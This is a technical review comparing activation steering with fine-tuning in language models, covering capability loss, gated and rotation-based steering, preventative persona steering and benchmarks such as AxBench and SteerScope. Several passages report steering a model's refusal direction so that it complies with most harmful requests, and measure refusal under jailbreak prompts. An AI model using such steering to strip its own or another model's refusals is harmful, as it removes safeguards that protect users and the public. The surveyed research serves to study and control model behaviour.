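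Directions overlap because a model probably represents many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. Under this superposition hypothesis, the concepts' directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations by 10 along one also moves them by 3 along the other.

This may be a bigger problem in small models, which have fewer dimensions to share among features. Vu and Nguyen steered refusal in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models with 7 billion or more stayed coherent at every setting, but two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, produced refusal phrases mainly in Chinese even though the prompts were in English, which suggests that the steering also changed something related to language.

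Raj measured this kind of spillover by steering one behaviour at $\eta = 0.20$ and tracking six others. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors weakly predicted the direction of the spillover (a rank correlation of 0.29) but was almost useless for predicting its size. Depth mattered more, with spillover averaging 3.6 percentage points at about 42% of the way through the model and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths tested. In three of Raj's four models, the layers that worked best for steering were also close to 42%, so the most effective place to steer may be one of the least selective.

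### How far Raj could steer

Raj's November 2026 study is the most careful attempt so far to find out how strongly contrastive activation addition (CAA) can be applied before a model's performance degrades. It covers Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and tests seven behaviours: sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

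For each model and behaviour, Raj first chose the layer that gave the strongest effect, without considering ability, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and chose among them with the loss budgets described earlier. A setting survived if, on new questions, it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget on all three protected tests.

| Permitted loss | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
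|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Steering changed behaviour almost as much on new questions as on those used for selection, raising the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 12.5. At the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures were on the ability tests.

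Some of those failures probably reflect Raj's conservative confidence bounds. A setting passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its change in score stays within the budget. Suppose steering changes whether an answer is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, and gains and losses are equally likely. The true loss is zero, but the interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the measured change, so the setting would fail a one-point budget more often than not. This matters much less with a three-point budget, so the survival rate there is more informative.

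Raj also checked that the behavioural effect came from the particular direction CAA uses. Random vectors, scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as CAA did, had almost no effect on the target behaviour, so disruption alone doesn't explain the change.

The results were worse on tests that the budget did not cover. Besides the 10.24-point average fall on GSM8K already described, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63% at the three-point budget, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 6%. The perplexity figure is based on 32,768 predictions per model. The GSM8K average is less certain because all 56 conditions used the same 64 problems and most showed no clear fall on their own.

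Steering usually had the intended effect on questions unlike those used to build the vectors, but the effect was weaker. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested them on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and statistically clear in nine. Vectors with a clear effect on their own subject typically had a little under half that effect on the other. Hallucination vectors transferred better, shifting answers on TruthfulQA in the intended direction in seven of eight cases.

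Raj then had the steered models write free-form answers to 24 prompts per behaviour. An AI judge, which Raj didn't validate against human ratings, scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

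Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination raised the hallucination score as much as steering towards it did, as one would expect if steering mainly made the models less accurate. Llama 3.1 failed to stop writing within 4,096 tokens on seven of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal and on five of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed those prompts before judging, so the scores leave out some of the worst outputs.

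### Large losses from feature steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses when steering with dictionary features. The study used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny", finds features that separate funny from ordinary text, and sets their values. The researchers applied 14 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, which required them to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. An AI judge rated behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

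| | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: MMLU | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The paper's headline figures compare Auto Steer with prompting. Auto Steer scores 46% on the smaller model, against 66% for prompting, and 73% on the larger, against 87%. Compared with the unmodified models, Auto Steer loses 17.8 points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger, for capability retention of 72% and 86%.

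Prompting caused no measurable loss of capability, but it also changed behaviour less than steering did. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much capability would be lost if steering changed behaviour only as much as prompting did. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and they acknowledge that a lower one might do less harm. The results for the 8B model are still bad for Auto Steer, because adding a prompt to it improved behaviour, coherence and accuracy.

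The loss of accuracy varied widely with the requested style. The 8B model's accuracy stayed near 61% when it was steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but fell to 33% for "emotional", 32% for "humorous" and 25% for "educational", which is no better than guessing on four-option questions. The models already use several of the less harmful styles when answering exam questions, so steering had little to change. But an educational style hardly conflicts with answering an exam question, and prompting for the same styles did no comparable harm. Sprejer and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the damage came from the steering method rather than the styles.

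They also counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the loss may come from failing to follow the format. They say that responses without the tag were usually incoherent. But across individual responses, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.3, so incoherence explains at most part of the loss.

### Studies that found small losses

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that earlier studies suggest steering generally preserves fluency, general knowledge and mathematical ability. In its own experiments on reducing unnecessary refusals, general capabilities also largely survived.

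Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence of this kind in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They built difference-in-means vectors for five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, and used them to shift models' answers to a moral questionnaire. They then tested 11 models on MMLU, using the same 2,000 questions each time. At a relative strength of 0.20, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine of the 11 lost less than one. At 0.40, the worst loss was 5.2 points.

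Steering lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions less than those of base models, which have only had pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score changed by no more than a quarter of a point at any strength, while its base version lost up to 5.2 points. One of the 11 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, adds no evidence because it scored 26.5% before steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

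The damage also depended on the type of vector. When Yu and colleagues replaced the moral vector with a combination of ten dictionary features, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 3.4 points at a relative strength of 0.20, compared with at most 0.6 for the original vector. The feature combinations usually moved the moral answers more too, so this doesn't prove that they do more damage for the same effect. It does show that two vectors applied at the same relative strength can do quite different amounts of damage.

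Vu and Nguyen report even smaller losses. Their method, described below, rotates activations instead of adding a vector. They tested it on six models at 36 angles, whose effects ranged from strong refusal of harmful requests to full compliance. Benchmark scores mostly stayed near those of the unsteered models and sometimes exceeded them. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which did worse on every benchmark across a wide range of angles. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a loss of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

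### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in where the steering acts and in what the model has to do while it is on:

| Study | Where steering acts | How the model answers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Probabilities of the answer letters | At most −2.25 at $\eta = 0.20$ |
| Vu and Nguyen | Activations that point towards refusal | A mixture of multiple choice and written answers | Little change, except on one 3B model |
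| Raj, protected tests | From the start of the answer | Probabilities of the options | Limited by the chosen budget |
| Raj, GSM8K | Every token of the answer | Written solution | −10.24 on average |
| Sprejer and colleagues | While the model reasons | Written reasoning, then a letter | −17.8 and −12.1 |

Differences in how the studies score answers probably explain much of the disagreement, since a model that writes out its answer is steered far more than one that only ranks options. Yu and colleagues steered one token and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Their result is good evidence that moderate steering leaves stored knowledge accessible, but weak evidence that the model can still work through a problem.

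Steering strength also matters, but these studies can't all be compared by strength because Sprejer and colleagues do not report theirs relative to the residual stream. Auto Steer's default strength may have been far too high. The same setting might also steer the 70B model less strongly than the 8B model, so the larger model's smaller loss of capability isn't clear evidence that larger models tolerate steering better.

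The target behaviour accounts for some of the remaining differences in capability loss. With the same model and tool, requests for emotion or humour reduce capabilities far more than requests for brevity. Steering refusal with Vu and Nguyen's method may do unusually little damage, because the method does not change activations that do not point towards refusal, and ordinary benchmark questions give a model little reason to refuse.

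These explanations all concern differences between studies that also differ in other ways. Only *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* compares different steered positions on the same benchmark, and whether its baselines worked at all depended on the choice of tokens.

### Steering only when needed

If unnecessary shifts cause much of the damage, an obvious remedy is a gate that turns steering on only where the behaviour calls for it. With a gate $g(h)$ between 0 and 1, the steered activation becomes

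$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$$

Vu and Nguyen use a simple gate that is 1 if the activation points towards the refusal direction and 0 otherwise. Without the gate, steering clearly raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's text at more than half of the angles. Adding it made perplexity lower, steadier and closer to that of unsteered text.

*GAPS* (2026) adds a gate for each of the thousands of numbers in the activation:

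$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}} \odot v)$$

The mask $m^{\text{sep}}$ is fixed in advance and selects the dimensions that distinguish the behaviour. The mask $m^{\text{post}}$ depends on the current activation and selects the dimensions that need changing. If both masks are 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to ordinary gated steering. The extra work per token is small, about as much as adding the steering vector. According to Raj, *GAPS* reports a better trade-off between behaviour and capability than earlier gates.

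How well a gate works depends on its threshold. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper on steering for honesty and compassion, a gated method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points because it steered neutral text towards honesty as if the text needed correcting.

Another way to avoid unnecessary shifts is to make them vanish on ordinary inputs. AlphaSteer, a 2025 method for steering refusal, borrows the null-space idea that AlphaEdit uses for facts. In its simplest form, the shift is a matrix multiplied by the activation:

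$$h' = h + \Delta P h$$

Here $P$ is chosen so that $Ph = 0$ for activations from a sample of ordinary prompts. As with AlphaEdit, the protection depends on how well that sample represents ordinary prompts in general. Sprejer and colleagues describe AlphaSteer as preserving usefulness on benign prompts, but *FineSteer* (2026) objects that AlphaSteer needs 12,000 general queries to learn its matrix and gives little control over how a prompt is steered once it has been selected for steering. *FineSteer* uses two separate steps, first determining whether a prompt needs steering and then composing a vector for that prompt.

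This method multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, $h' = (I + \Delta P)h$, so it is another kind of steering that a weight change could reproduce.

### Rotation and narrower interventions

Adding a vector usually changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. Angular Steering changes only the direction. It picks a plane defined by two perpendicular directions of length 1, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and turns the part of the activation that lies in that plane to a chosen angle $\theta$:

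$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

Here $h_P$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the plane. Suppose its coordinates are $(3, 4)$, so its length is 5. Rotating it to an angle of zero gives $(5, 0)$. Adding 7 along $b_1$ instead would give $(10, 4)$, with a length of about 10.8. Rotation does not change the part of the activation outside the plane and cannot make the activation longer, so it has no strength setting that could be too high.

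Rotation does not obviously beat addition on the target behaviour. In one test, both methods, after tuning, made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give harmful answers to 87.5% of harmful requests, and results on the other models were similarly close.

The reported gain in stability comes from the choice of plane. Vu and Nguyen use one fixed plane, defined by the refusal direction and the main way that direction varies between layers. Earlier methods in effect use a different plane for every token, defined by the refusal direction and that token's activation. Since the activation carries everything else the model is representing, rotating it within that plane can disturb unrelated concepts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, text from the unsteered model had a perplexity of 2.6. Rotating in the fixed plane gave an average of 2.1 across all angles and a peak of 2.7, while rotating in the token-specific plane gave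 an average of 4.8 and a peak of 33.5.

Those averages cover the whole circle, including extreme angles that nobody would choose, so they overstate the advantage over a well-tuned steering vector. Lower perplexity also isn't always better. Vu and Nguyen found that perplexity fell as the models became more likely to answer harmful requests, apparently because such text was more predictable to them than refusals.

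Steering a smaller part of the model can also do less damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steers a few attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, instead of the whole residual stream. It selects heads that mainly affect style and have little effect on facts or on following instructions. This changes the model's persona as intended and reduces coherence much less than steering the stream does.

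### Training a model to tolerate steering

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland et al., 2024) proposes changing the model, whereas the remedies so far change the steering. Before steering, the developer trains the model so that, on harmless prompts, its predictions with the vector switched on stay close to its predictions without it. The training penalizes the KL divergence between the two.

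Because this training changes the weights, switching off the vector no longer restores the original model. The training may also have side effects of its own. Retaining capabilities becomes a training goal, much as it does when developers add a KL penalty to fine-tuning.

### Steering during training

Anthropic's 2025 paper on persona vectors, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, combines steering and fine-tuning in a different way. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The paper addresses the common problem of models picking up unwanted traits when fine-tuned on flawed data. A developer can subtract the trait's vector whenever the finished model runs, or use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

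Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can prevent the weights from learning that trait, as a simplified example shows. Suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of 3 along a useful skill and 5 along sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning puts both shifts into the weights. If a steering vector already supplies the 5 during training, shifting the weights toward sycophancy would not reduce the loss, so the weights learn only the 3. When the developer removes the vector, the model keeps the skill without the added sycophancy. If the vector supplies 7, the weights learn −2 to compensate, and the final model is less sycophantic than it was before training.

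Anthropic announced that preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation in model capabilities", as measured by MMLU. One reader disputed this, estimating from the published results that a steering coefficient of 1 cut the score for evil from about 90% to 50% but also lowered MMLU from about 58% to 50%. That would be a substantial loss, because guessing scores 25% and the drop would remove about a quarter of the model's margin above chance.

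Another reader asked whether steering during training would do more harm on ordinary data, and the researchers replied with a preliminary test on correct medical answers. MMLU was 72.4% before fine-tuning, 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.3% after fine-tuning with a strong "evil" vector added. The two fine-tuned models made equally few medical mistakes. In that one test, steering during training seemed to prevent the MMLU loss from ordinary fine-tuning.

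Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, then compared the two ways of using a persona vector more directly. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, which also made it hallucinate more. They then increased each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level:

| | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
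|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| After fine-tuning, no steering | 0 | 93% |
| With steering while the model runs | 2.0 | 37% |
| With steering during training | 1.25 | 79% |

Steering during training had far smaller side effects than steering at inference time, and the comparison is fair because both methods reached the same level of hallucination. Training-time steering also preserved MMLU scores at every coefficient tested, while inference-time steering lowered them substantially.

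The task is especially hard for inference-time steering. As Chen and Arditi point out, the model has trouble distinguishing newly taught facts from made-up ones, since both lie outside what it originally learned. A vector that suppresses unsupported statements may therefore suppress the new facts too. They also steered every layer at once, a severe intervention that may have made the damage worse.

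An outside audit mostly supports the claim about MMLU. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, steering a single layer during training. As they raised the coefficient from 0 to 3, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points for any model and trait, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. They didn't test the "evil" vector that prompted the dispute.

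But steering only one layer during training also did much less to remove the traits. Even at the highest coefficient, hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above on all three models, and sycophancy scores ranged from 28% to 76%. MMLU scores may have stayed stable partly because the intervention was weak. They also did not reflect a large change in how often the models refused harmful requests.

The same audit doesn't show which method preserves more ability, because Tang and colleagues measured MMLU only for preventative steering. They also applied inference-time steering to the original models, which showed little of either trait, but preventative steering to models that fine-tuning had pushed to trait scores between 89% and 100%. Inference-time steering brought every trait score below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% in all but one case, where it fell to 40%.

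## Direct comparisons under one protocol

A few projects have compared steering and fine-tuning on the same models with the same tests. Some steering methods do better than some kinds of fine-tuning, and others do much worse. In the two largest comparisons, a well-written prompt strikes a better balance between changing the intended behavior and damaging other capabilities than nearly all of these methods.

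### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could make a model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the user had asked. The concepts came from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 models, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". There were four tasks of 500 concepts each, one for each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models.

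Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The modified models then answered ten everyday instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 values, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contained the concept ($C$), how well it related to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

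$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study that uses the same scoring, gives some examples. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. Asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommended sights in Beijing. It got 2 for concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was zero.

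These are the average scores over the four tasks:

| Method | What it changes | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by a trained low-rank change | 0.741 |
| SFT (2B model and 20 concepts only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, by a trained low-rank change | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along an untrained direction | 0.239 |
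| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Activations, along a dictionary direction | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting does best and fine-tuning comes second. Fine-tuning's second place depends on counting LoReFT as fine-tuning, which they do because it trains on example answers. If LoReFT instead counts as a learned activation intervention, like other forms of ReFT, an activation method beats both SFT and LoRA. ReFT-r1, which they class as steering, also scored higher than LoRA on one of the four tasks (0.630 to 0.602, at layer 20 of the larger model).

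Untrained vectors did far worse, even though difference-in-means vectors were among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that detects a concept well is evidently not always good for producing it.

The benchmark measures control more than capability retention. Its single score combines target effect and side effects, so 0.239 could mean that the vector had little effect, that it ruined the text, or some of each. It covers only two side effects, poor fluency and answers that stray from the instruction, so a model could lose much of its arithmetic ability without scoring lower. Wu and colleagues did find that raising the strength lowered the instruction score for every steering method.

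Jørgensen and Hansen argue that sparse-autoencoder features scored low on AxBench partly because they were badly labelled. AxBench used descriptions of each feature written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, so that a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, features labelled from several of the forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but below prompting.

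This shows that AxBench underrated the features, but the LoRA score still comes from AxBench's concepts. Nobody retrained LoRA on the new ones, so this isn't a new comparison between the two methods. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, perhaps because they are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

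### SteerScope's composite score

SteerScope (October 2026) uses AxBench's concepts and three judge scores but tests side effects much more widely. Yang and colleagues applied 23 methods to Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. Nineteen change activations, and the other four are LoRA, SFT and two kinds of prompting.

Of the 15 metrics, one measures the target effect, using AxBench's concept score. Eleven measure side effects:

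- relevance to the instruction and fluency, from the AI judge
- MMLU, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE (language understanding), from the probabilities of the candidate answers
- written solutions to the easiest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark
- IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark
- two measures of social bias
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones

The remaining three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data.

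The composite score averages the eleven side effects. For each metric $j$, the loss is the fall from the unmodified model's score, divided by the range $s_j$ of the metric:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j^{\text{unmodified}} - x_j^{\text{modified}}}{s_j}$$

For metrics where a lower score is better, such as unsafe answers, the subtraction is reversed. Suppose fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, a loss of 0.20. MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, a loss of 0.04, and SuperGLUE rises by two percentage points, a loss of −0.02. If nothing else changes, $D = 0.22/11 = 0.02$. This composite looks negligible even though the text is noticeably worse, and an improvement on one test can hide a loss on another.

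On both models, any activation method with a higher target effect than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. For prompting, another language model wrote a short instruction for each concept. The best activation method on AxBench's measures was A-PSR, the all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, which sets a separate strength for each token. At its best strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

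So steering can achieve more than prompting, but it damages the model's capabilities. Since a prompt of this kind has no strength setting, steering is still useful to someone who needs a stronger effect and can accept the damage. Trained interventions generally had better trade-offs between effect and damage than untrained vectors.

Weak steering sometimes improved the side-effect scores. On the smaller model, some methods raised MMLU accuracy at low strengths. The gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction. A small random disturbance wouldn't produce this pattern, so the concept's direction probably overlaps with something the test depends on.

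Weighting all eleven metrics equally is an arbitrary choice, and Yang and colleagues tested how much it mattered. They recomputed every composite score with a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method, at any strength, beat prompting on both target effect and side effects. When every possible set of weights was equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in 99.83% of draws on the smaller model and 99.92% on the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures dropped to 88.61% and 92.07%.

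The result doesn't depend on equal weights, but every draw reuses the same measurements, so the test can't reveal errors in them. Being unbeaten in this sense is also a fairly weak distinction, because the method with the largest target effect is always unbeaten, however much damage it does.

### Which steering method, and which fine-tuning?

SteerScope's comparison across languages gives separate English results for each method. The figures below are changes on a scale from 0 to 2. Each adjustable method ran at the strength that gave it the best overall score in English.

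| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: instruction loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: instruction loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| SFT | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.207 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
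| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

The methods have different target effects here, so one clearly ranks above another in the table only if it has both a larger gain and smaller losses.

On the 2B model, LoRA had more than three times the concept gain of difference-in-means steering and about a ninth of its fluency loss. It strayed from the instruction slightly more (0.304 versus 0.265), but this difference is small compared with the gap in concept gain. From these two methods alone, one would conclude that fine-tuning does less damage than steering.

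The comparison between LoReFT and SFT suggests the opposite. LoReFT had a slightly larger concept gain than SFT (1.207 against 1.173), a smaller instruction loss (0.420 against 0.685), and less than half the fluency loss. On the 9B model, LoReFT again beat SFT on all three measures.

LoRA and LoReFT are the most closely matched pair. In SteerScope, both have rank 4, act at the same four layers and train only on examples that contain the concept. LoReFT had the larger concept gain on both models but also the larger losses, so neither is clearly better. Settling the question would require a full trade-off curve for each.

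The comparison also depends on model size. On the 2B model, A-PSR had a larger effect than LoRA but did more damage. On the 9B model, its concept gain was 72% larger than LoRA's, and it did almost the same damage. That is the strongest evidence in SteerScope for steering over LoRA, though LoRA may have been at a disadvantage. It did worse on the 9B model than on the 2B model, and its learning rate on the 9B model was more than five times as high.

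Some of the loss in instruction following comes from the task, because the language model that wrote the training answers was told to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A method that imitates such answers well will learn to wander off the subject, so SteerScope counts some successful training as damage.

The judge is also imprecise. In AxBench, five people rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person, but the human raters often disagreed, so a difference in fluency loss such as 0.028 versus 0.038 means very little.

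### Other languages and smaller training sets

To see whether an effect learned from English examples carries over, Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Their retention score divides the average gain in overall score in those four languages by the gain in English:

| Method | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.00 | 0.95 |
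| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SFT | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The target effect usually persisted in languages other than English, but the side effects grew. With difference-in-means steering on the 2B model, the concept gain was 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, while the fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and the instruction loss from 0.27 to 0.61. Of the 13 methods with enough effect to compare on that model, 11 had a larger instruction loss in the other languages and nine had a larger fluency loss.

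A method can have high retention and still do more damage. LoRA scored 0.94 on the 9B model even though its instruction loss rose from 0.19 to 0.51, because its concept gain also rose, from 0.82 to 0.99, and the two nearly cancelled out. A vector from a linear classifier had the highest retention, 1.23, but little effect in any language.

Methods also differed in how many examples they needed. Yang and colleagues retrained them on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and compared the results with those from all 144. Difference-in-means steering and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples. HyperSteer uses a separate network, trained on many concepts, to generate the steering vector. LoRA, A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach their full effect.

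A further experiment used 24 examples per concept and repeated the training on five different selections of them. These are the average gains in overall score:

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (no examples) | 0.785 | 1.062 |
| A-PSR | 0.628 | 0.914 |
| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.587 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.095 |
| SFT | 0.375 | 0.320 |
| Difference in means | 0.027 | 0.209 |

With this little data, difference-in-means steering beat LoRA on the larger model, but LoRA was far ahead on the smaller one. Results also depended on which examples were chosen. On the 2B model, SFT's gain on a typical concept had a standard deviation of 0.161 across selections. The standard deviation for difference-in-means steering was much smaller, at 0.039, but still larger than its average gain.

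### What SteerScope doesn't test

SteerScope provides less evidence on fine-tuning than on steering. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues ran SFT on 20 concepts instead of 500. The cross-language comparison, which supplied the English figures above, includes 13 of those concepts for SFT on the smaller model and 15 on the larger, compared with 50 concepts for every other method. SFT's large instruction loss may therefore partly reflect which concepts were sampled.

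They also tested LoRA, SFT and LoReFT at only one strength each, but most activation methods at 14. Scaling the weight changes, as Xu and colleagues did, would have produced trade-off curves for fine-tuning too. Without those curves, we can't tell from these data how much damage LoRA would do if it were scaled down to match the effect of a difference-in-means vector.

Every method that acts at a single layer used layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger. Some of the apparent effects of model size could therefore be due to the layer's relative depth. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

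Inserting a concept is also an unusual task. Fine-tuning a model to mention baseball in every answer differs from training it to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests, and none of the 23 methods involves RLHF. The task probably suits prompting especially well, because these models can already follow instructions like "mention baseball."

Giving every method the same training data is difficult, even in a careful comparison. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with rank-one versions of LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks, and every method intervenes at every token. But the steering methods use two datasets, one to find the steering vector and one to set its strength, while LoRA and ReFT train only on the second.

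### Turning steering vectors into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which weights to change. They edit individual attention heads and MLP neurons, each of which writes its own contribution to the residual stream. If component $i$ has output matrix $W_i$ and the steering vector at that point is $v_i$, the edit is

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}\, \frac{(W_i^{\top} v_i)^{\top}}{\|W_i^{\top} v_i\|}$$

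For an input $h$, this edit shifts the component's output along $v_i$ in proportion to $v_i \cdot W_i h$, the component's existing output in that direction. A positive $\lambda_i$ amplifies that output and a negative one suppresses it. The edit has no effect on tokens where the component outputs nothing along $v_i$. A fixed steering vector, which amounts to a change in a bias, instead adds the same shift to every token it acts on.

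The size of each edit depends on $g_i$, the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and the component's output for an average input:

$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho a,\; 0)}{\rho(1-a)}$$

The edits require no gradient descent. The constants $\rho$ and $a$ control how large they are and how many components they affect. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, for example, the cutoff $\rho a$ is 0.16. A component with a similarity of 0.10 is unchanged, one with 0.20 gets $\lambda = 1$, and one with −0.18 gets $\lambda = -0.5$.

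The method targets three behaviours: refusing harmful requests under jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), preferring true answers, and reasoning more briefly. For each behaviour, Sun and colleagues used two models to compare the method with CAA and two other forms of steering. At matched performance on unrelated tests, the method beat the strongest form of steering by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length.

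The paper's appendices give figures for more models. Safety here is the percentage of jailbreak prompts the model refuses. Ability is average accuracy on GSM8K, a commonsense test, and a programming test.

| Model and method | Safety | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, unmodified | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
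| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unmodified | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

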